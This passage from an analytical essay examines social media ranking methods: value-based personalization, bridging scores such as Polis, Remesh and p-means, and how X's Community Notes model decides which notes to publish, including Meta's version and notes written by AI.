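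Most people who had to maintain their preferences themselves did not do so. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the comparison group made one refinement in total, and one of its members forgot that the system existed. Xu and colleagues also expect few of Meta's users to give instructions, which would leave most people with the ordinary ranking.

### Whose reading of the post?

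Ranking by values also depends on the model identifying the same values in a post as the user would, and people themselves disagree about this. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated the values in 30 posts from X. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed a concern for equality, but they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility. Agreement was low overall, and an off-the-shelf language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other. People also disagree about the values in other kinds of text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten, and made the same choice 62.4% of the time.

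Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used ratings from the same research to argue that GPT-4o's labels are good. GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while a typical person's were 1.07 points from the average of the others. Both findings can be true. If two readers give a post 0 for humility and two give it 6, a model that gives it 3 matches the average exactly but is three points off for each reader. The average might be good enough for a ranking that everyone shares, but a personal feed should follow its user's own reading.

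Personalizing the labels helps. *Whose Values?* adapted a model to each person using a few of that person's own ratings. The model's predictions then agreed with the person's other ratings considerably better than other people's ratings did. Providing ratings takes some effort, which most users seem unwilling to spend on their feeds.

Typed instructions avoid some of the problem, because a user can say what they mean by humility. But the model still determines what counts as "unbiased" or "affects my ride to work", and the user sees only the posts it lets through.

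### What an explanation adds to a rating

A written instruction can include the reason that a rating leaves out, and it can apply to posts that nobody has rated yet. For example, muting the manufacturer blocked the recall notice, but a model following the instruction "No adverts for bikes" could have shown it.

How much closer depends on what people write. An instruction such as "nothing from bike companies" doesn't include the user's reason, and a system like Meta's, which deletes posts that match a dislike, might remove the recall notice along with the adverts.

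Value labels are a less direct guide to whether someone has reason to see a post. A post can express a value without giving the reader any way to act on it, and can be useful without expressing one. A quotation about kindness would score highly on caring. A message that a neighbour needs a lift to hospital on Tuesday might score lower, though someone who cares about their neighbours has far more reason to see the message. Schwartz's values describe what matters to a person in general, but whether a particular post serves those values depends on the person's circumstances.

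Neither approach currently does well on the counterfactual test, because none of the systems described here checks a post against up-to-date information. The text of the old bus notice stays the same after the company drops its plan, so the notice keeps its value labels and still matches "anything that affects my ride to work". Reading posts makes a ranking sensitive to reasons that show in the text, such as the subject or the tone, but not to reasons that depend on facts elsewhere.

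Instructions partly pass the correction test. The cyclist could type that the stop is staying, and a good model would hide the notice. But this would change only the cyclist's own feed, so the other passengers would still see the notice.

### Who writes the list

Any list of values leaves some out. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's because it is broad, well tested and short enough to fit on a screen. They acknowledge that it may miss values specific to a culture, that GPT-4o may favour Western ones, and that they tested the method only on Americans. They also discuss the risk that a platform or a government could use the same method to force values on everyone. To do this, whoever runs the system would only have to set the weights centrally.

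Critics of full user control worry that people will shut out every view they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population. The interview researchers suggest that a system could propose "nutritious" options, such as feeds with less partisan animosity. A suggestion seems acceptable if it comes with reasons and users can turn it down. A hidden limit would be closer to the cafeteria manager's salad, since it would work whether or not anyone saw a reason for it.

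Free text frees users from choosing from a fixed list, but the model still partly shapes their choices, less visibly, through its suggestions and its interpretation of vague words. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose more open ways of choosing. Individuals could adjust their feeds in plain language to reflect conscious goals as well as habits. Communities could publish feeds built on shared values, and a daily ballot could let all users vote on a temporary priority, such as more local news. A ballot would involve far more people in the choice than leaving it to a research team or a company, but small groups, such as the few hundred passengers who use one bus stop, would rarely win.

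## Scoring approval across opposed groups

Instructions and value sliders change what one person sees, but they do little to change what other people write. Ovadya (2022) points out in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that attention brings money and power, so politicians, journalists and others who post will produce more of whatever a ranking promotes. Even if all users chose their own rankings, a writer could succeed by attacking one side to please the other. Ovadya wants rankings to favour posts that people on both sides value.

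### What bridging rewards

Ovadya illustrates the idea with two parties, green and blue, and a platform choosing posts for Igor, a green. An engagement ranking effectively infers Igor's party from past reactions and shows posts that greens react to. Only one post got likes from members of both parties. A bridging-based ranking puts that post first, even though no green wrote it, and puts the most divisive post last.

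*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice, which is older than its name, to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. YourView gave each member a credibility rating that rose when people who disagreed with them about an issue supported their comments. Polis and Remesh, two platforms for large public consultations, apply the idea to short comments that participants write and vote on. Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, and the United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya. The best-known example on social media is Community Notes, which X uses to attach corrections to posts.

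The goal of bridging in Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) is to increase understanding and trust across divides, not to make everyone agree, so it leaves room for productive conflict. Drivers and cyclists could both approve of a post that fairly explains what each side wants from a new road layout and still vote differently on the layout. Showing people more posts from the other side is a different approach, and Ovadya cites evidence that it can increase polarization.

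No platform can measure understanding and trust post by post, so most systems use a proxy called diverse approval, the degree to which people who normally disagree all approve of an item. To calculate it, a platform has to decide who counts as opposed and how to combine their approvals.

### Finding the groups

On Remesh, the organizers usually name the groups in advance. Konya and colleagues used Remesh from April to July 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The process produced a set of joint statements, each with at least 84% agreement from every side. The participants were already working for peace, so the figure is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. Naming the groups suited the situation because everyone knew what the sides were, and each side needed to know that the other couldn't win by turning up in larger numbers.

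Naming groups works less well when there are many of them. If organizers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, every subgroup gets something like a veto. Participants vote on only a small sample of the comments and the software predicts their other votes, so one wrong prediction about one small subgroup can rule out a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore added statements that did well on a second score, borrowed from Community Notes.

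Polis finds the groups from the votes. It fills in missing votes with averages, places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and groups them into two to five clusters. Nobody has to declare a side, but the clusters depend on which comments people wrote.

Community Notes places each person on a continuous scale of viewpoints instead of in a cluster. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the system under its original name, estimates each person's position from their past ratings using matrix factorization.

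### Combining their approvals

Let a₁ be the share of the first group that approves of a post, a₂ the share of the second, and so on. Polis multiplies these rates, while Remesh takes the lowest:

Polis score = a₁ × a₂ × …

Remesh score = min(a₁, a₂, …)

Both formulas give a post zero if one group rejects it completely, but they can rank different posts first. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 100 people in groups of 70 and 30. Suppose the 70 are drivers, the 30 are cyclists, and 60 people approve of each of three posts.

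| Post | Drivers approving | Cyclists approving | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| B | 30 of 70 (43%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| C | 60 of 70 (86%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0 | 0 |

Remesh picks post A because it scores a post by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. For a fixed total number of approvals, that score is highest when both groups approve at the same rate. Polis picks post B because it multiplies the two rates. For the same total, the product is highest when equal numbers of people approve in each group, because that creates the most pairs with one approver from each group. Post B has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, and post A has 42 × 18 = 756.

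For a public dispute, A seems the better choice, since most drivers didn't approve of B. But scoring by the lowest rate also has a drawback, because A's Remesh score would still be 0.60 if all 30 cyclists came to approve of it.

Blair and colleagues propose a refinement of each approach. In both formulas, w is the first group's share of the population:

pairwise disagreement = 4 × w × a₁ × (1 − w) × a₂

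p-mean = (w × a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) × a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

Pairwise disagreement measures the number of pairs of approvers from opposite sides relative to the whole population. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.36, the same order as under Polis. Unlike the Polis score, it doesn't depend on how the people who disapprove are divided between the two sides. If the town had 50 drivers and 50 cyclists, with 30 of each approving of B, the Polis score would fall from 0.43 to 0.36, while pairwise disagreement would stay at 0.36.

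The p-mean lets the designer choose how much the less enthusiastic group matters. When p is 1, the score is the overall approval rate, so all three posts get 0.60. When p is −1, A still gets 0.60, but B gets 0.52 and C gets 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the lowest approval rate among the groups, as on Remesh.

### Why one division isn't enough

Blair and colleagues mainly object that Polis and Remesh rely on a single division of the population. Suppose a town has 40 drivers and 40 cyclists, and half of each group own their homes while the other half rent. All 40 owners and no renters approve of one post. Half the owners and half the renters approve of another, with equal numbers of drivers and cyclists among them. If the platform only compares drivers with cyclists, the posts tie at 50% approval in each group, even though the first completely divides owners from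 renters.

Their solution is to use every comment as a division. To score comment x, the system takes each comment y in turn, separates the people who approve of y from those who don't, and calculates how well x does across that split. It then averages the results over all m comments:

score(x) = (1/m) × Σ (score of x across the split made by y)

With pairwise disagreement, this average is proportional to the total disagreement among the people who approve of x, where two people's disagreement is the share of comments on which their votes differ. The platform can compute it without deciding what the groups are.

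The choice of score can greatly change the ranking. Blair and colleagues used data from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters marked which of 12 candidates they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval. Arlette Laguiller had a lower approval rate, and her approvers disagreed with one another less than Bayrou's did. Both new scores ranked Bayrou first, but the Polis score ranked Laguiller first and Bayrou 11th because of where it happened to draw the clusters.

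Missing votes make clustering even less reliable. Public Polis datasets typically contain about 15% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid votes at random, the Polis ranking got noticeably worse once fewer than half were left, while their own ranking held up well. They ran Polis's clustering once, on the final data, whereas the real platform updates its clusters as people vote, so its rankings may be somewhat steadier than those in the test.

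Averaging over many divisions has limitations. In the 2002 election data, pairwise disagreement chose Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval, while the p-mean chose Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval but more varied support. The method also counts every comment equally, so several comments about a trivial issue can outweigh one about the issue that divides people. Blair and colleagues suggest that people or language models could give some comments less weight.

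### What approval from both sides rules out

All these formulas rest on the same inference, that if groups who disagree about other things approve of the same post, the post probably offers something both groups can recognize as a reason. The argument is that loyalty to one side can't explain the approval.

A small model shows how much this helps. Suppose there are four kinds of post, and a driver and a cyclist approve of each kind with the invented probabilities below. The last column assumes that they decide independently.

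| Kind of post | A driver approves | A cyclist approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a sound point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Flatters drivers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Shows a funny cat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Repeats a myth that both sides believe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

One driver's approval doesn't help distinguish a sound point from flattery, because drivers approve of both equally often. If a cyclist also approves, the odds that the point is sound rather than flattery become eight times what they were before anyone voted. Approval from a hundred more drivers wouldn't change the odds. This is why, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) recounts, X replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm for its notes after simple voting proved vulnerable to partisan coordination.

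But the cyclist's approval doesn't help distinguish the sound point from the cat or the myth. Cross-group approval is strong evidence that people aren't approving out of group loyalty, but it isn't evidence against causes that affect both groups alike.

### Shared tastes and shared mistakes

The cat is the less serious problem. The inference isn't wrong here, since enjoyment is a reason to watch something and drivers and cyclists share it. But a shared reason can be unimportant. Ovadya accepts that platforms may need to promote information the public badly needs over posts that are "bridge-building but frivolous", and *Bridging Systems* lists shallow content as an open problem for diverse approval.

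Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give an example of shared interests crowding out stronger ones. On a platform for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Boston Celtics and the New York Knicks, the only posts that interest both groups are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both. A bridging-based ranking would fill the feed with posts about him, though most fans came to read about their own team.

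Mistakes that the opposed groups share are a worse problem. Some people on the left and the right have the same prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it could score very well. Drawing the groups differently might help if members of the minority use the platform and the score gives their disapproval enough weight. It wouldn't help with a false belief that nearly everyone holds, because no group would vote against posts that repeat it.

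### The same vote for different reasons

People can also approve of the same comment for very different reasons. Blair and colleagues applied their scores to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The top comment by the Polis score predicted that customers would have to pay more, that some would accept this, and that others might spend less and go out less. An opponent of the wage could agree because higher prices are a reason to reject it, while a supporter could agree because they think the wage is worth the higher prices. Their agreement on the forecast is useful common ground, but the votes alone don't show that they draw opposite conclusions from it.

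A study of AI answers shows how hard it is to tell whether opposed groups approve of something for the same reasons or different ones. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. One kind of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Opponents' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and they liked them nearly as much as answers that argued only for their own side.

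Both sides may have approved for the same reason, that the answer was fair. Or each side may have approved because the answer included a paragraph giving its own view, and tolerated the other paragraph. Stray and colleagues asked participants separately whether the answer was fair and whether it included their view, but the ratings were too strongly correlated to distinguish these explanations. Asking people why they approved would be more informative than collecting more votes.

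### Bland posts and unwelcome truths

The obvious way for an author to win everyone's approval is to say nothing that anyone could object to. In the Seattle conversation, the comment ranked highest by pairwise disagreement said that "something needs to be done" about income inequality and that the new wage was a good but imperfect start. It had 72% approval, more than the top comments under the other two scores. Its author took a side but risked very little. Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes less weight when using them to divide people into groups, but a platitude could still win.

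In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) worries that pressure to win approval from opposed groups would change what people say about serious issues. Clyde asks whether climate advocates should soften deeply troubling news to make it more widely acceptable, and argues that extreme views are sometimes necessary to move a society forward. A campaign that begins with a small minority will usually do badly on any score that requires its opponents' approval.

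A true statement can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of a false election rumour among one party's supporters, a correction may please the other party and annoy the people who believed the rumour, so it would score low. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their method to questions of value. They ask whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing.

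*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) concedes that cross-group approval is "not obviously the right approach" to correcting misinformation, but defends it on the grounds that if the group most likely to believe a falsehood rejects a correction, the correction won't change that group's mind, so little is lost by not showing it. This is a good argument about persuasion, and requiring cross-group approval also gives writers a reason to word corrections so that the people who most need them will listen. But a correction that committed believers reject can still be worth showing to people who are undecided or haven't yet heard the rumour.

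### What one user has reason to see

Scores based on groups can also undervalue a post that matters to an individual. Suppose the cyclist's town has 20,000 users, and the only ones who approve of the bus stop notice are the 300 who use the stop. If drivers and cyclists are equally likely to use it, 1.5% of each group approves. A joke that 30% of each group likes would have a Remesh score 20 times as high and a Polis score 400 times as high.

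The result depends on whom the platform counts. Revel and colleagues ask whether to include everyone on a platform or only the people who saw a post. If only the passengers saw the notice and only viewers counted, its approval rate could be close to 100%. But the platform would first have to know who uses the stop, which it can't learn from an approval score. The cyclist's recall notice has the same problem, since almost nobody else in town owns that model of bike.

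Approval scores can also go out of date. If the bus company drops its plan, the old notice keeps its score until passengers come back and change their votes.

Revel and colleagues tested a way to protect smaller groups. They used comments about campus protests from Remesh sessions with about 300 Americans, and selected the eight comments with the most approval across left, centre and right. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. The researchers then added a requirement called justified representation. With n users and k places, any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment must include at least one person who approves of a selected comment. With 300 users and eight places, the requirement applies to groups of 38 or more.

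With the requirement, the share of people who approved of none of the selected comments fell from 15% to 4%, and the selected comments had almost as much cross-group approval as before. These results came from re-ranking old data in which software had predicted many of the votes, so a live feed might do less well. The requirement also wouldn't get the bus notice selected, because with eight places among 20,000 users, a group needs 2,500 members to qualify.

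A feed therefore needs some measure of what matters to each user alongside any bridging score. Ovadya accepts this in practice, describing bridging as one weight among several, large enough to cancel any reward the rest of the system gives to division. *Bridging Systems* leaves open where bridging is appropriate and how heavily to weight it. A large weight makes sense for public disputes such as the road layout, and a small one for bus notices and basketball.

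### Who gets to choose

Clyde has another objection, which applies whichever formula a platform uses. Members of a citizens' assembly, who are chosen at random, spend several days hearing evidence and arguing, and leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. In a bridging-based feed, an algorithm selects the posts and users take no part in the reasoning behind the selection. On Klenk's view, a platform that picked posts only because they made people calmer would be acting like the cafeteria manager. Diverse approval is less open to this charge than a direct measure of animosity, because it depends on people's own judgements of the posts.

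Clyde was responding to an early version of the proposal, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). In the later report, Ovadya replies that no ranking is neutral. Even a newest-first feed favours people who post constantly, and letting everyone choose their own ranking reflects an individualist idea of what is legitimate. Most people don't want to be addicted or to see their democracy weaken, which undercuts the claim that engagement ranking gives people what they want. Ovadya argues that any ranking influences society, so a platform can't avoid that influence by declining to choose bridging.

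Ovadya doesn't trust companies or politicians to decide what a ranking should reward, because companies want profit and both could use control over attention to entrench their power. Ovadya instead proposes "platform democracy", in which assemblies of randomly selected users would decide. South Korea has used similar assemblies for nuclear policy and France for climate policy. Ovadya accepts that an assembly might reject bridging, and that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism. Until assemblies decide, Ovadya would make bridging the default, since nobody voted for engagement ranking either.

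These replies are a good answer to the complaint that bridging interferes with a neutral system, but they are weaker support for bridging as the best replacement, because someone could defend surveys or user instructions in the same way. An assembly is a reasonable way to decide whether to use bridging, but it would also have to choose whose disagreement counts and how to combine the approvals. In the French data from 2007, the same candidate ranked first or 11th depending on technical choices of that kind.

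## Running cross-group approval at scale: Community Notes

Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, is the largest working example of scoring by cross-group approval. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how well it works.

### From a proposal to a published note

Any user can request a note on a post, but only contributors can write or rate notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), becoming a contributor requires at least six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record. A contributor writes a short note with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until the note passes, only contributors can see it.

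An algorithm decides which notes pass. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes its main model, which X refits every hour to the ratings that about 1.5 million people have given to about 3 million notes. The model counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that rater u gives note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

| Term | Meaning |
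|---|---|
| μ | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| iᵤ | How much more lenient this rater is than others |
| iₙ | How helpful the note is beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain |
| fᵤ | The rater's position on a scale of viewpoints |
| fₙ | The note's position on the same scale |

The product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. The terms μ, iᵤ and iₙ are called intercepts, and iₙ is the note's score.

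The system estimates all these values together by making the following total as small as it can:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared viewpoint factors)

The last two parts are penalties that pull every value towards zero. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the other, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible and the rest to the note's helpfulness.

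X shows a note to everyone if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Its status can change for two weeks after the note is written, and then it locks.

Suppose a post claims that a new cycle lane will close the high street to cars, and two contributors propose notes. The first note calls the claim false and adds that drivers always make things up. The second links to the council's plan, which keeps the street open to cars. Ninety cyclists and ten drivers rate both notes. Suppose also that μ is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and cyclists are at +0.6 on the viewpoint scale and drivers at −0.6.

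| | fₙ | iₙ | A cyclist's rating | A driver's rating | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Second note | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A plain average would rank the first note slightly higher. But the model attributes much of that note's support to the cyclists' viewpoint, so the note fails both conditions, while the second note passes both.

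The meaning of the model's viewpoint scale isn't set in advance, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that on X it closely matches political ideology, with the left at the negative end. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X limits the scale to one dimension to keep the model from fitting noise and expects to add more as the data grow. For now, the objection that Blair and colleagues raised against Polis and Remesh applies here too, since a note that divides homeowners from renters could pass if the left and the right like it equally.

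### Why good notes wait

The penalty on intercepts also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte shows this by looking at the residual, which is what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. If a note has k ratings and their average residual is r, then:

iₙ = r × k / (k + 8.97)

It is as if every note started with about nine ratings from people who found it of no help at all. A note therefore reaches 0.40 only if:

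r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

| Ratings (k) | Average residual needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.42 |

In the cycle lane example, when a typical rater calls a neutral note helpful, that rating has a residual of 0.8. Even if every rater found the note helpful, it would need nine ratings to pass.

Some rule of this kind is sensible, because a few early ratings could come from luck or from the author's friends. But Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met all the main model's conditions except the score. About a third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. However, among those old enough to have a complete record, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% got none after the third.

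The same arithmetic means that a helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note has 20 ratings with residuals that add up to 11.6, so its score is 11.6/28.97 = 0.4004, just enough to pass. Then someone who calls most notes helpful and shares this note's viewpoint rates it helpful. If μ is 0.2, the rater's leniency is 0.3 and the viewpoint term is 0.2, the residual is only 0.3. The score drops to 11.9/29.97 = 0.3971, so the note no longer passes.

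Approval from raters on a note's own side can also remove the note from view, because the model may revise its estimate of the note's viewpoint and attribute more of the existing support to that viewpoint. Bridging is meant to discount such approval, and a yes from someone who says yes to nearly everything is weak evidence. But it seems wrong for even weak evidence in a note's favour to remove it from view.

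### How many notes appear, and when

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes. They appear an average of 26 hours after the post according to one study, and 65.7 hours according to another. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites both figures in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

Some proposed notes should be rejected, so a low publication rate isn't a failure in itself. But in one study the Board cites, 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it, which is more worrying.

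Coverage seems to be worst on the subjects where people disagree most. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, examined X posts that spread false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found notes on only 13 of them; 93.1% had none, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That count doesn't separate posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts whose notes failed to pass.

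*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a clear case of the latter. A right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated vote counts in the Los Angeles mayoral race, and others took the changing numbers as proof of fraud. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none passed. This is the election rumour problem from the discussion of bridging scores, where people who believe a rumour can block its correction.

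The notes that do appear have a good record for accuracy, at least in medicine. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Cross-group approval can't rule out a mistake both sides share, but raters here also had a source to check, and people already disagreed about vaccines.

### What a note does to a post's spread

Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. Posts that attract notes differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Some of this research instead compares each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that had followed the same path until the note appeared.

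A note has a much smaller effect over a post's whole life, because about 80% of the post's engagement has usually happened before the note becomes visible. If resharing follows the same timing and a note halves the remaining reshares, it prevents about a tenth of the total. Laprevotte also reports that introducing the programme in stages produced only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation, which is consistent with this rough estimate.

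X keeps showing notes even though they reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. That counts in X's favour on the origin test, though X loses fairly little when a note arrives after most of the engagement has happened.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a way to publish more notes without replacing the model of raters. Under this proposal, X should publish a note if it has already published another on weaker evidence.

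The rule describes each note with eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from people far out on that side. To pass, a note must be at least as strong on all eight as at least five notes that X has already published. No note that X has rated unhelpful may match or beat it on all eight, and its total support must reach about eight typical ratings. It must also still pass after one hypothetical rating of the strongest opposition is added. If the raters' estimated positions and the record of past decisions stay fixed, another supporting rating can never make a note fail.

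Laprevotte applied the rule to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them, or 10.7%. The rule would have published 105,019, including 75.4% of those X published. To compare quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These people are less likely than other raters to have come to a note because its subject interested them.

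| Published by | Notes | Random raters calling them helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| The rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

If X published the rule's selections as well as its own, it would publish 14.9% of proposed notes, and the added notes would be about as well liked as those that only X selected. For notes that both would publish, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, a small reduction in a 26-hour delay. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because X takes very long to publish some notes.

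A replay also can't show how publishing a note earlier would change its later ratings. Of the notes the rule added before their status locked, 34% would have failed on the evidence available when it locked. Rechecking notes until their status locked would leave 22,351 additions, with 91.0% of random raters calling them helpful. Laprevotte acknowledges that the rule would make it easier for coordinated accounts to get a note published, though harder for them to suppress one. The replay also measures quality by approval, so it can't establish whether the extra notes are true.

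### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based at first on X's open-source algorithm. That September, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*, Meta's chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, said that only 6% of the notes people had written had been published.

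Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out of an expansion of Community Notes. In its opinion of March 2026, the Board replied that the delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources "raise serious doubts" about how far notes can deal with harmful misinformation. The Board had only some confidential figures from Meta and reasoned mostly from research on X, and it neither endorsed nor opposed expansion in general. These doubts are the Board's, although Laprevotte cites the opinion as Meta's own conclusion that its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

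The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of some countries, including those in crisis or conflict and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also questioned the single viewpoint scale. One expert it consulted imagined a country with a clear divide between liberals and conservatives, where contributors rate notes according to whether a post supports a particular football star. The model would learn the football divide, because that would best explain the ratings, and would give higher scores to notes that bridge it.

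In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers there. The Board responded that notes are not an adequate replacement, The Straits Times reports. Notes also rely on fact-checkers, who are among the sources that notes on X cite most often.

Meta said the US programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people had seen a note in July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that this is few notes for so many contributors, about one for every 28. None of the three figures shows whether a note reached people in time or changed what they believed.

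### Notes written by AI

X announced in July 2025 that it would let AI systems write notes. According to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*, these systems have to earn the ability to write by contributing, as people do, and their notes carry a label and are scored the same way as people's notes. Human contributors still rate the notes.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes proposed between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of those written by people. Some of this gap may come from the choice of posts, because AI writers only receive posts that enough users have flagged, and such posts probably attract more raters.

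Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The human rate was about twice the rate for human notes in general, which suggests that the choice of posts explains much of the gap that R Street found.

The AI notes in this trial did worse partly because they arrived later. They had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an average residual of 0.56, while one with 51 needs 0.47. Individual raters preferred the AI notes, rating them about 0.10 higher on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the middle of the viewpoint scale and on the left, but almost no higher on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note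 on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that readers saw in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta later reported that X itself runs the six dominant ones. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from X's Community Notes team, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the company's own system, the Community Writer, generates 52% of the notes that X shows widely.

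Miller and colleagues stress that users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes appear. Raters do make the final decision, and this can stop errors. Months into Donald Trump's second term, an AI note found by Columbia Journalism Review claimed that his presidency had ended in January 2021, and raters kept it from appearing. But raters can only choose among the notes submitted, and the company now writes about half of those that appear. If the Community Writer tends to overlook a kind of claim or source, the ratings won't reveal it.

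Writing more notes also doesn't fix the shortage of ratings. Many government websites block automated visitors, so DiResta's own AI note writer often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official has already published. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to allow AI note writers, though people may use AI to help them write notes.

### What happens to the raters' reasons

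Community Notes collects some of the reasons behind its ratings. Meta's contributors explain each rating by choosing from a list of reasons, such as whether the note is relevant, easy to understand and neutrally worded. Raters on X can attach similar tags, which Li and Bakker used to show that people found the AI notes less biased and better sourced.

The rating equation doesn't use these reasons, only each person's rating of 1, 0.5 or 0. Reasons could affect publication only through the further checks. If one contributor calls a note unhelpful because its source doesn't support it, and another because it is hard to read, the two ratings have the same effect on the note's score. Yet the first problem should probably keep the note from being published, while the second only requires clearer wording.

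X has also collected people's reasons for liking or disliking ordinary posts. In June 2025 it began a pilot that asks some contributors about posts in their feed that show early signs of being liked, as Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported. Contributors can choose answers such as "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me", according to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*. These answers could help a bridging score distinguish posts that make a sound argument from posts that are just funny.

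X wants to use the answers to develop an algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different views. According to Social Media Today, X said at the launch that the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help to spotlight such posts. The feed formula that X described in May 2026 still ranked posts by what each viewer would probably do. X has tried the method on ordinary posts, but there is no public sign that it ranks the main feed this way.

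### Adding a note or moving the post

Platforms can use the same approval score to attach a note or to reorder a feed. Moving the false post about the high street down the feed means fewer people see it, but those who already believe it learn nothing. A note shows readers the council's plan next to the claim, so they can judge for themselves.

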